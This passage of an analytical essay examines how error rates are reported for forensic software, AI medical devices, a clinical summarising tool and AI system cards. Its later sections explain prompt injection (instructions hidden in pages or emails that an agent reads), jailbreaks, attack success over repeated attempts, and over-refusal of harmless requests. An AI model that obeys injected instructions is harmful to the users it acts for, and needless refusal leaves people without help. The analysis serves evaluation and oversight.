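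Both decisions were about procedure, and neither found Cybercheck reliable. Prosecutors had meanwhile withdrawn the Mendoza report two days before its Daubert hearing, and then the reports in three more cases. Mendoza pleaded guilty. Brad Gessner, the county prosecutor's chief counsel, defended the earlier trials by saying that detectives had independently found some of the same things. Such agreement is some evidence that a report is right, but it can't show how often other reports are wrong.

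New York uses a different test, Frye, which requires that scientists in the relevant field generally accept a scientific method. In 2023, a New York judge barred Cybercheck because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted, according to the NBC report in the AI Incident Database.

The state police nevertheless cited Cybercheck that year when they charged Edward Holley with a murder committed in 2003. Gomez (2024) obtained messages showing that the police knew of prosecutors' concerns about Cybercheck (*News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police*). The special prosecutor said she had "not relied" on Cybercheck, but she wanted to use results from TrueAllele, a DNA program that scientists had tested on samples of known origin.

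### DNA mixtures

A phone or a car seat often carries DNA from several people. A laboratory measures which genetic variants are present and how strong each signal is, but the measurements don't show which variants belong to whom. TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, tries many combinations of genetic profiles, gives more weight to those that explain the measurements well, and calculates a likelihood ratio for the suspect.

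Scientists can test this by mixing DNA from known donors and comparing each mixture with the profiles of people who contributed and people who didn't. A ratio above 1 for a non-contributor is false support for inclusion, and a ratio below 1 for a contributor is false support for exclusion. Because profiles are data, scientists can compare one mixture with thousands of non-contributors.

The size of the false ratios matters as well as their number. If the model is right, the average ratio among non-contributors is at most 1:

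sum over all possible results of P(result | non-contributor) × [P(result | contributor) ÷ P(result | non-contributor)] ≤ 1

The non-contributor terms cancel, leaving probabilities that can't add up to more than 1. It follows that at most one non-contributor in 1,000 should receive a ratio of 1,000 or more, since otherwise those people alone would push the average above 1. In a test with 10,000 non-contributors, about 10 could reach 1,000 without casting doubt on the model. If 40 did, the software would be overstating the evidence. (Brothers share much of their DNA, so a test on unrelated people doesn't settle the risk for a suspect whose brother was at the scene.)

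New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), in an opinion by Chief Judge DiFiore. The evidence included about 25 validation studies. Four came from laboratories working independently of the company, and one used samples made by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The software gave accurate and reproducible results with as little as 15.6 picograms of DNA, a few cells' worth. The results varied more below that amount and with more complex mixtures.

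Independent reviewers have found such testing too narrow. The presidential council that called for black-box studies in 2016 accepted the published evidence on three-person DNA mixtures for some programs, but only where the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. NIST concluded, in a review first issued as a draft in 2021, that too little test data was public for outsiders to assess the reliability of mixture interpretation. NIST accepts the general approach, as the Wakefield court noted, but that acceptance doesn't show how well a given program and laboratory handle a given kind of sample.

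Holley's lawyers similarly argued that their client's samples contained DNA from at least three people in very small amounts, beyond what scientists had accepted. Kim rejected this in *People v. Holley* in February 2025 without holding a hearing. The samples contained 625 and 210 picograms, both above the defence's own 200-picogram threshold for a small amount, and the New York State Police had run two studies with up to four contributors. That reasonably answers the objection about the total amount of DNA. But a person who supplied a tenth of the 210 picograms left only 21, and a tenth is half the council's minimum share. A test has to cover the suspect's likely share of the mixture as well as the total.

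The prosecutors also argued that TrueAllele "computes accurate error rates". An error rate that the program computes for itself is a prediction from its model. It becomes evidence of accuracy only when laboratories compare it with the number of non-contributors who actually receive false support.

Testing one program also doesn't show that another is accurate. A New York appeals court held in 2023 that results from a different DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, should not have gone before a jury without a Frye hearing, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2023). The court let the conviction stand because the other evidence was so strong.

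### The error rate factor in Daubert

The Daubert test takes its name from a 1993 Supreme Court case and applies in federal courts and many states. The lawyer Robert Anello lists its main factors in an article for MagLaw, his firm's website:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

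A court weighs these factors together, and none has a fixed threshold. In United States v. Sterlingov, a 2024 money laundering case, a judge admitted the results of software that traces cryptocurrency payments, although nobody had compiled an error rate for it. Federal appeals courts have also accepted DNA software, partly because error rates "could be calculated". That is a much weaker requirement than a published rate for samples like the one in the case. Even a published rate may depend on a choice the court never hears about, such as how a study of firearm examiners treated inconclusive answers.

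The flexibility exists because a good method may be too new for a large study, or may have so many uses that a single rate would mean little. But a judge who admits evidence without an error rate should at least keep the jury from hearing a confidence score in its place. Cybercheck's 97.25% satisfies none of the four factors, because it is neither a test result nor a rate.

### Proposed Rule 707

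Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to come from reliable methods, reliably applied. It clearly covers an expert who relies on software, but it may not cover software output that a party presents without an expert. For example, a police employee who ran a face recognition search could testify to the result without knowing how the system works. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert.

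The committee published the proposal in August 2025. It then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Supporters such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association argued that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that such output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

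The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the rule and later predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" in a 13-page letter, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Other critics thought the term "machine-generated" was far too broad, or saw no problem yet that required a rule. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) objects that the text would encourage unreliable evidence. The worry makes sense, since a rule for presenting AI output without an expert could seem to encourage the practice.

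On 7 May 2026 the committee put off action and revised the draft, as its chair explains in Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The new version covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A party could do without one only in exceptional circumstances, for example with "convincing validation tests" and studies showing a low error rate. The draft note to judges suggests that they check whether:

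- the developer or others validated the system in circumstances similar to the case
- independent evaluators have tested it
- the system keeps records that would let someone reproduce or audit the output

Cybercheck would struggle on all three questions, but Rule 707 would not have applied to it. The rule would bind only federal courts, and only when no expert testifies. Cybercheck's reports went to state courts, with Mosher as the expert. A judge who already has the power to assess an expert's method can ask those questions without a new rule, provided the defence requests a hearing.

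The committee scheduled a meeting with technical experts for 15 October 2026, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the rulemaking as stuck amid protests from lawyers and judges. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that even if the committee goes ahead, the rule could not take effect until more than three years after May 2026.

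## Performance figures missing from medical AI clearances

The FDA reviews medical software before companies can sell it, whereas courts tend to examine a program like Cybercheck after the police have already relied on it. The agency also advises makers of diagnostic tests on how to report errors, including how to handle unclear results. But most of the summaries it publishes for AI devices include neither sensitivity nor specificity, so a hospital may have to ask the company selling a product how often it is wrong.

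### Clearance by comparison

Most AI devices reach the US market through a procedure known as 510(k), after a section of the law. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer names an older device that is already legally on sale, called the predicate.
2. It shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent", which means that it has the same purpose and is about as safe and effective.
3. If the FDA agrees, it clears the new device and publishes a summary.
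4. Other manufacturers can then use the new device as a predicate for their own.

The manufacturer doesn't need a clinical trial if it can show equivalence in another way, for example by running the software on stored scans. A new kind of product with no suitable predicate can take the De Novo route, which requires the company to show that the device itself is safe and effective. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval. Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues reported in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (February 2026) that 96.5% of 1,016 AI devices had come through 510(k).

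*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) traced the predicates of the devices authorised in 2024. Of 141 different predicates, 50 did not use machine learning, so a company can get clearance for an AI product by comparing it with conventional software. The median review took 151 days, compared with 372 days for a De Novo request. A buyer cannot work out a product's error rate from its equivalence to another product unless somebody has published the other product's rate.

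The FDA keeps the full submission and publishes only a summary, which the manufacturer writes in the case of a 510(k). *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* acknowledges that these summaries "may lack some types of information needed by specific stakeholders". If a summary gives no sensitivity, outsiders can't tell whether the company measured it and showed it to the FDA or nobody measured it.

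Reports of harm after clearance don't supply the missing figures. Researchers who searched the FDA's database of adverse events found 489 reports about 36 AI devices, including one death. The database doesn't record how often doctors used each device, so nobody can calculate a rate from those reports. Doctors also can't report a missed tumour if they never learn that the software missed it.

### What the surveys found

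Several research teams have read large numbers of the public documents. Their samples overlap heavily, so the five results below do not independently confirm each other.

| Devices | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 691 | September 1995 to July 2023 | 24.0% of summaries gave sensitivity, 22.0% specificity |
| 903 | Not stated here | 55.9% had a clinical performance study at clearance |
| 1,012 | 1970 to December 2024 | Average transparency score 3.3 out of 17; over half gave no performance metric |
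| 168 | 2024 | 29.2% gave both sensitivity and specificity |
| 1,357 | Up to 5 December 2025 | 2.5% had a link to a registered trial |

For the survey of 691 devices, six researchers extracted data from the FDA's summaries. They found sensitivity in 166 summaries and specificity in 152, so at least 14 gave sensitivity without specificity. Only 43 gave precision, though omitting it can be reasonable because it changes with prevalence. Fewer than half gave a sample size, and the median among those was 300.

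This survey's abstract mixes two denominators in one sentence. It reports that 6 devices (1.6%) had data from randomised trials and 53 (7.7%) had data from prospective studies, which collect new cases instead of using old records. The 7.7% is a share of all 691 devices, but the 1.6% is a share of the 368 whose summaries described a study design. Out of all 691, 0.9% had data from randomised trials.

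The review of 1,012 summaries scored each one on 17 items about how the company had built and tested the model. Scores improved slightly after 2021, when the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts issued principles for good machine learning practice, rising by 0.88 points on the 17-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23).

For 2024, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 49 of 168 devices (29.2%) with both rates. Its discussion section puts the share at "less than one-fifth", which contradicts that count. The 29.2% is the figure to use. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported the finding on 903 devices from a study in JAMA Network Open.

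The most widely quoted survey, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), linked only 34 devices to registered trials. Twelve of these had posted results, and three had trials that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The team found the trials by extracting registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, so it would have missed any trial that a summary didn't link to. The title is therefore easy to misread, because "3 actually tested" counts only the devices this search could find. The abstract also calls all 34 trials prospective, but the paper's table lists four as retrospective.

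One of the researchers, Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, told AuntMinnie in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that clearance is "the beginning of due diligence, not the end". The team added that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep".

### Devices with no sensitivity to report

Many of the other 76% of devices don't answer a yes-or-no question, so their absence from the 24.0% isn't necessarily a failure. The FDA's list includes PET scanners with software that corrects for movement, and THINQ, a program whose accuracy was tested against brain images labelled by experts. Neither sorts patients into sick and healthy. For THINQ, the useful figure is how closely its results match the experts' labels.

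The share of devices with a reported sensitivity should be calculated only among devices that detect or diagnose something. The surveys sort devices by medical specialty, which doesn't show how many such devices there are, because radiology accounts for about three-quarters of all devices and includes both devices that detect or diagnose and devices that don't. The table shows how the share changes with the missing number, assuming that all 166 reported sensitivities belong to devices that give yes-or-no answers.

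| Share of the 691 devices that give yes-or-no answers | Number of devices | Share of these that reported sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 691 | 24% |
| 75% | 518 | 32% |
| 50% | 346 | 48% |
| 30% | 207 | 80% |

So the surveys support the claim that most summaries lack these rates, but not that most companies with a sensitivity figure left it out. The finding that over half of 1,012 summaries gave no performance metric is harder to explain away, because programs that measure or clean up images can also make errors that can be counted. For example, noise-reduction software could erase a small tumour.

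The 2.5% also needs careful interpretation, because a trial that counts deaths would make little sense for software that measures a liver. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group of ordinary medical devices, so their figures can't show that AI devices have weaker evidence than others.

### DermaSensor

Some summaries give enough counts to work out everything an overseer needs. DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines white light into a mole or patch of skin and analyses how the light scatters. It displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", and includes a score from 1 to 10 with the second result. The FDA authorised it in January 2024 to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer patients aged 40 or over with lesions the doctor already considers suspicious.

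The device came through the De Novo route, and Innolitics' *DEN230008* reproduces the FDA's decision summary. In the main study, 30 primary care doctors in the United States and Australia used the device to scan 1,579 suspicious lesions on 1,005 patients without seeing its results. They biopsied every lesion, and specialists in skin pathology settled the diagnoses. Checking every case this way, which the street trials of face recognition did not do, allowed the researchers to count misses as well as false alarms.

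| | High-risk lesions | Benign lesions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Investigate Further" | 214 | 1,074 | 1,288 |
| "Monitor" | 10 | 281 | 291 |
| Total | 224 | 1,355 | 1,579 |

"High-risk" covers melanoma, two skin cancers that are more common (basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma), and 19 severely atypical moles. Sensitivity was 95.5% and specificity was 20.7%. Precision was 16.6%, barely above the 14.2% that a device would get by flagging every lesion. A "Monitor" result is more informative, because it lowers the chance that a lesion is high-risk from 14.2% to 3.4%.

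Now take 1,000 patients who have one suspicious lesion each, with the same share of high-risk lesions:

| Who decides | High-risk, flagged | High-risk, missed | Benign, flagged | Benign, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors in the main study | 118 | 24 | 393 | 465 |
| Device alone | 136 | 6 | 680 | 178 |
| Doctors judging photographs | 116 | 26 | 479 | 379 |
| Doctors judging photographs, with the device's result | 130 | 12 | 580 | 278 |

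The last two rows come from an experiment in which 108 doctors judged images of 50 lesions with and without the device's result. Half of those lesions were malignant, so the table applies the doctors' sensitivity and specificity to the more realistic mix of malignant and benign lesions in the main study.

Used alone, the device would catch 18 more high-risk lesions than the doctors and flag 287 more benign ones, or about 16 false alarms for each extra catch. When doctors used it as an aid, there were between seven and eight false alarms for each extra catch. The FDA accepted the low specificity because missing a melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary referral, and because the doctor still makes the decision. The FDA also estimated that doctors who referred enough patients to match the device's sensitivity would have a specificity of only 9.0%, which means about 100 more benign referrals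 per 1,000 patients than the device would cause.

The study's results were per lesion, however, and about a third of its patients had more than one lesion. A patient with two benign lesions would get at least one "Investigate Further" result about 96% of the time if the two results were independent.

The decision summary also includes a lower and less certain detection rate for melanoma, which the overall rate of 95.5% doesn't show. The device caught 24 of 29 melanomas, or 82.8%, with a confidence interval from 64% to 94%. Melanomas were 13% of the high-risk lesions but half of the ten misses. The overall rate is higher because the device caught nearly all of the basal cell and squamous cell cancers, which were much more common.

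The "Monitor" result was also unstable. In a separate test on 64 lesions, agreement between repeat scans was 94.8% for positive results but 46.0% for negative ones. A doctor who gets a "Monitor" result and scans the same lesion again may well get the opposite result. The FDA judged this acceptable alongside the clinical results and required the information in the product's labelling.

### Publicity for the same device

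In a press release headline, DermaSensor claimed 96% sensitivity and said missed skin cancers were cut "by half". 24x7's *FDA Approves DermaSensor Skin Cancer Evaluation System* repeated the 96% and added that a lesion with a negative result had a 97% chance of being benign. MedTech Dive compared the 96% sensitivity with 83% for primary care doctors.

All of these figures are correct, but the 97% is less impressive than it sounds because 86% of the lesions were benign. "By half" matches the experiment with photographs, in which the share of cancers that doctors missed fell from 18.0% to 8.6%. In the same experiment, the share of benign lesions they would have referred rose from 55.8% to 67.6%, an increase of about a fifth in false alarms.

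The press release also said that the precision of a positive result ranged from 6% for a score of 1 to 61% for a score of 10, but precision doesn't rise steadily with the score. Only 3.3% of the 213 lesions with a score of 2 were high-risk, no more than among lesions marked "Monitor". Nearly half of all flags had a score of 3 or below, and about 94% of those were false alarms.

DermaSensor does publish its device's specificity. Its results page gives the 20.7% and explains that this is the share of biopsied benign lesions that the device classified correctly. By June 2026, a compendium for doctors, DermaSensor (2026), described specificity as a benefit, saying the device "ruled out 21-33% of benign lesions" that doctors had biopsied as suspicious. That wording is accurate and useful, because each lesion ruled out could save a biopsy, but readers have to work out for themselves that the device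 flagged the other 67–79%.

Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* reports that an earlier skin cancer device left the market because its 10% specificity led to unnecessary biopsies. Another device, Nevisense, has a specificity of 34% and is still on sale.

In March 2026 the FDA moved optical devices for detecting melanoma out of its highest risk class, so new ones can now use the 510(k) procedure (FDA, 2026). If their summaries omit performance figures, as most of those in the surveys do, buyers and others outside the FDA will be unable to repeat the calculations above.

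### Breast screening with a control group

DermaSensor's main study compared the device's results with biopsies, but it could not show what happens to patients whose doctors act on those results. A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening came closer. Gommers and colleagues reported its findings in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or, as usual, by two radiologists without it.

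Because the researchers could not biopsy every healthy woman who attended screening, they counted "interval cancers", which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the control group, without an increase in false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer, a cancer news site.

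An overseer therefore gets detections, false alarms and misses, each next to the figure for ordinary practice. Having all of them also helps in reading the sensitivity. Suppose the control group had 100 interval cancers and the two groups were the same size:

| | Control group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 282 | 363 |
| Interval cancers | 100 | 88 |
| Total | 382 | 451 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |

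The AI group has about 70 more cancers in total, although random assignment should have made the groups almost equally likely to develop them. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found later anyway, and some might never have caused harm. If the AI's only effect had been to find 12 cancers that would otherwise have been missed, sensitivity would have risen to 77%. So about half of the improvement comes from the extra cancers. Finding them early may be very valuable, but sensitivity alone can't show whether it is.

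Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an earlier paper from this trial, but the trial is almost certainly not one of their 34. Their table of locations lists no trial conducted entirely in one country outside the United States, though the location of one trial is unknown.

### Pieces Technologies' hallucination rate

Hospitals also buy AI that writes text, and for such products even the unit of error can be unclear. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. Text-generating AI sometimes "hallucinates", meaning it produces false or misleading statements. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised that "critical" hallucinations occurred at a rate below 0.001% and "severe" ones at a rate below 1 per 100,000,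 which is the same limit.

A rate per 100,000 means little until the company explains 100,000 of what. Pieces had announced that its software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At exactly 1 per 100,000, the number of severe hallucinations in them would depend on the unit:

| Unit | Severe hallucinations in 5.4 million summaries |
|---|---|
| Summaries | 54 |
| Statements, at 20 per summary | 1,080 |
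| Words, at 300 per summary | 16,200 |

The lengths are assumptions, but any realistic lengths would give a similar spread. "Severe" also needs a definition. A wrong drug dose would surely count, but it's less obvious whether an invented family history would.

The company's figure also depends on who looked for the errors. If the company counted only errors that doctors reported, the figure would have the same weakness as ShotSpotter's 97%, because busy staff may not notice a mistake or may correct it without telling anyone. If it checked a random sample instead, it would have needed about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 contains one. At two minutes each, checking them would take 10,000 hours.

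In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced an agreement with Pieces after an investigation. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company their patients' data in real time. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the state alleged that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and may have violated its law against deceptive trade practices. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) quotes the agreement as stating that doctors and other staff were "meant to" rely on the products when treating patients.

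Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also complained that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement. Healthcare Dive reported that the company's press release said the agreement was not a financial settlement. The case ended in a voluntary assurance, so no court tested the rate, and the allegation remains unproven.

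Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that Pieces must either clearly disclose in its advertising what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement runs for five years unless Texas rescinds it earlier. Fox Rothschild's *AI Companies Need to Be Transparent, Texas AG Says* (2024) advises other AI companies to define any metric they advertise and describe how they calculated it. A hospital could use the definition and the calculation method to estimate how many severe errors to expect in its own wards. An auditor's approval would be less useful if the hospital still didn't know whether the rate was per summary or per word.

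## Safety rates per attempt in AI system cards

AI laboratories must choose a unit for counting failures, as Pieces did with its hallucinations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports two results for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. In OpenAI's own test, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, counted per query. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who could try 15 times had an 8.5% chance of success.

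Both figures can be correct. The first suggests that about two in every thousand attacks succeed, and the second that a persistent attacker succeeds in about one scenario in twelve. They differ partly because the first is based on single attempts and the second on groups of 15, and partly because the tests themselves differ.

### From a prompt to a percentage

A laboratory produces a safety rate roughly like this:

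1. Somebody writes or collects the prompts. Anthropic's harmful requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. OpenAI uses difficult conversations from real use, and has AI attackers write "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions.
2. The laboratory decides what to test. This can be the bare model, or the model with a system prompt (a product's standing instructions) and extra safeguards such as classifiers.
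3. It runs the model on each prompt, sometimes many times.
4. A grader decides whether each response was acceptable. The grader may be another AI model, a person, or a program that checks whether an attack achieved its goal.
5. The laboratory divides the acceptable responses by a total.

The total varies even between rates with similar names:

| Rate | Used by | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless response rate | Anthropic | Harmful prompts |
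| Appropriate response rate | Anthropic | Whole conversations |
| "Safe" rate in simulated mental health conversations | OpenAI | The model's messages |
| Defender success rate | OpenAI | Queries |
| Attack success within 15 attempts | Both, from Gray Swan | Scenarios |

Suppose a model has 100 conversations of ten replies each, and 20 of the 1,000 replies break the rules. Its safety rate per message is 98%. The share of conversations with no bad replies is 80% if each bad reply falls in a different conversation, but 98% if all 20 fall in just two.

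Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, gives results for both single responses and whole conversations. On single prompts about suicide and self-harm, the model's responses were harmless 99.28% of the time. It behaved appropriately throughout in only 69% of longer conversations on the same subject (plus or minus 9 points). An older Claude model wrote the user's side of these conversations, using personas and tactics described by policy experts. The two tests also used different prompts and grading rules, so counting conversations instead of responses doesn't explain the whole gap. But for an overseer worried about long conversations with distressed people, the 69% is the better starting point. That figure rose to 90% with the system prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai, its consumer site.

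### One attempt or fifteen

If an attack succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attacker makes k independent attempts with the same chance each time, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

For Gray Swan's result, set this equal to 0.085 with k = 15. Then (1 − p)^15 = 0.915, and taking the fifteenth root gives 1 − p = 0.9941. So 8.5% within 15 equal, independent attempts means about 0.6% per attempt. OpenAI's 99.79% corresponds to a failure rate of 0.21% per query. The formula shows how both would grow:

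| Attempts | At 0.21% each | At 0.59% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 15 | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 19% | 45% |
| 500 | 65% | 95% |

The number of attempts to assume depends on the attacker. Someone targeting one company's agent can keep trying, so what matters is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Someone who sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes makes one attempt on each. At a success rate of 0.59% per attempt, that attacker could still expect to compromise about six agents.

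Anthropic points out that its toughest tests favor attackers by letting them refine their methods on the test scenarios themselves. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. These differences are a reason not to read the 500-attempt row as a forecast.

OpenAI's card also has a jailbreak test in which the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. A chart of that score for several values of n is more useful than a single rate because readers can choose the number of attempts that fits their case.

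### When some scenarios are easier to attack

The formula assumes that every scenario is equally hard. Suppose instead that a test has 100 scenarios, and attacks on one of them succeed 60% of the time while attacks on the other 99 never do. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.6%. But after 15 attempts the attacker has almost certainly broken the one weak scenario, so the success rate is 1% instead of 8.5%, and further attempts won't raise it.

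Anthropic's two most detailed cards give rates for one attempt and for 15 on Gray Swan's benchmark, so readers can check the formula against real results:

| Model and card | Measured, 1 attempt | Formula, 15 attempts | Measured, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, September | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
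| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The smallest rates are too heavily rounded for a precise check, but the formula gives too high a figure every time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, its result is nearly twice the true figure. When the formula is used to convert a rate for 15 attempts into a rate for one, the result is too low, so the 0.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a minimum. If 8.5% of the scenarios failed on every attempt and the rest never failed, the average rate per attempt would be 8.5%.

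The July card's test of Opus 5 operating a computer through its screen is a more extreme case. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in 15 of the 2,800 attempts, or 0.54%. All 15 successes were in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded 7.5% of the time. If the scenarios had been equally difficult, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about nine of them. A customer whose work resembles the vulnerable scenario faces a much higher risk than the average suggests. Readers can see this because Anthropic gives counts for both attempts and scenarios.

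### Why 99.79% and 8.5% don't convert

The rates of 0.21% per query and at least 0.6% per attempt do not measure the same thing, because they come from different attacks. OpenAI's internal test uses GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions and ran them on a version of the model with safeguards enabled.

The improvement over earlier models was much larger on the internal test. Failures there fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%, while the 15-attempt rate on Gray Swan's test fell threefold, from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5%. This is probably because OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so the internal test resembles the training more closely than Gray Swan's does. A threefold drop is still large, and it's the one I would expect an overseer to plan around.

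Results with the same benchmark name may not be comparable. Opus 5 had a 15-attempt rate of 2.0% in July, on 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 put the rate for Opus 5 at 4.8%, on 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The September test also ran with classifiers that could pass a request to an older model. Astra's rate was 8.5%, so Opus 5 looks about four times as robust as Astra on the July figure but less than twice as robust on the September one. The September comparison is fairer because the attack sets used on the two models were almost the same size and came from the same rounds of competition, although the safeguards still differed.

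### Right once or right every time

Repeated attempts matter for ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. Suppose a model answers 97% of a test's questions correctly on a single try, and the testers then ask every question five times. If the model always fails the same 3%, it still gets 97% right all five times. If instead each answer has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the model gets only 0.97^5, or about 86%, right all five times.

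In the second case, the model is unreliable on about one question in seven, although it gets only about one in thirty wrong on a single try. The single-try score is 97% either way, so an overseer can't use it to tell the two kinds of model apart. For a system that will handle the same kind of case every day, the share it gets right every time is usually the figure to ask for.

### Harmless responses and needless refusals

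A model that refused every request would have a harmless response rate of 100% but would be useless. System cards therefore need to report an over-refusal rate alongside the harmless response rate, measured on a separate set of prompts that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer. In terms of the invented crowd from the beginning, the harmless response rate is close to sensitivity, and the over-refusal rate is a false positive rate.

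Anthropic prints both for Opus 5 and four other models. These are the results on the API, the service through which developers use a model, without a system prompt:

| Model | Harmless response rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% |

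Compared with Opus 4.8, Opus 5 gave a harmful response to about 112 more of every 10,000 harmful prompts and refused 26 fewer of every 10,000 harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the extra responses could do. Anthropic attributes the increase in harmful responses mainly to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that gave more practical detail than they should have. Sonnet 5 gave harmful responses more often than Mythos 5 and also refused harmless prompts more often, but a reader who saw only the rate of harmless responses to harmful prompts could not tell that it refused more.

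With the claude.ai system prompt, Opus 5 moves in the other direction. Its harmless response rate rises to 98.54% and its over-refusal rate to 0.47%. That looks like a stricter threshold, but thinking may also contribute, since the model always thinks before answering on claude.ai, while the API figures combine results with and without thinking.

Anthropic chose the mix of subjects and languages behind the 96.34% figure, and real users send a different mix, so the figure is not the share of users' requests, or even of their harmful requests, that Opus 5 handles safely. Nor does 0.09% mean that the model refuses nine in every 10,000 ordinary requests. Applied to a million requests of which 1,000 were harmful, the two rates would give 37 harmful responses and about 900 needless refusals. But most ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or spreadsheets, are much less likely to provoke a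 refusal than the sensitive prompts in the test.

The tests also leave out safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, so the reported over-refusal rate can be far lower than the rate customers experience. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless prompts on the API, but that test ran without the classifiers that sent 195 of the 262 SRE Bench tasks to other models. For Fable 5, *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a refusal rate of nearly 100% on one tester's biology and cybersecurity questions.

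Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that, of the models tested in security work, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use tasks and refused malicious ones least often. Readers need both results, because either one alone would give the wrong impression.

### Why laboratories choose hard prompts

Suppose one model fails on one in every 10,000 ordinary requests and another fails on two. The first is twice as safe, but a test of 1,000 ordinary requests would probably find no failures in either. Laboratories therefore look for prompts that are likely to cause failures.

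OpenAI introduced its current benchmarks because models had nearly reached the top score on the older ones. It built them around cases where its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses", and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. To measure factual mistakes, it similarly tests models on conversations that users had flagged as containing errors. In February, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 likewise introduced "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of the model's safeguards.

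*GPT 5.5*, an outside review of an earlier OpenAI system card, called a 99.8% score "way too high to represent a realistic test" and criticized OpenAI for not describing exactly what it was measuring.

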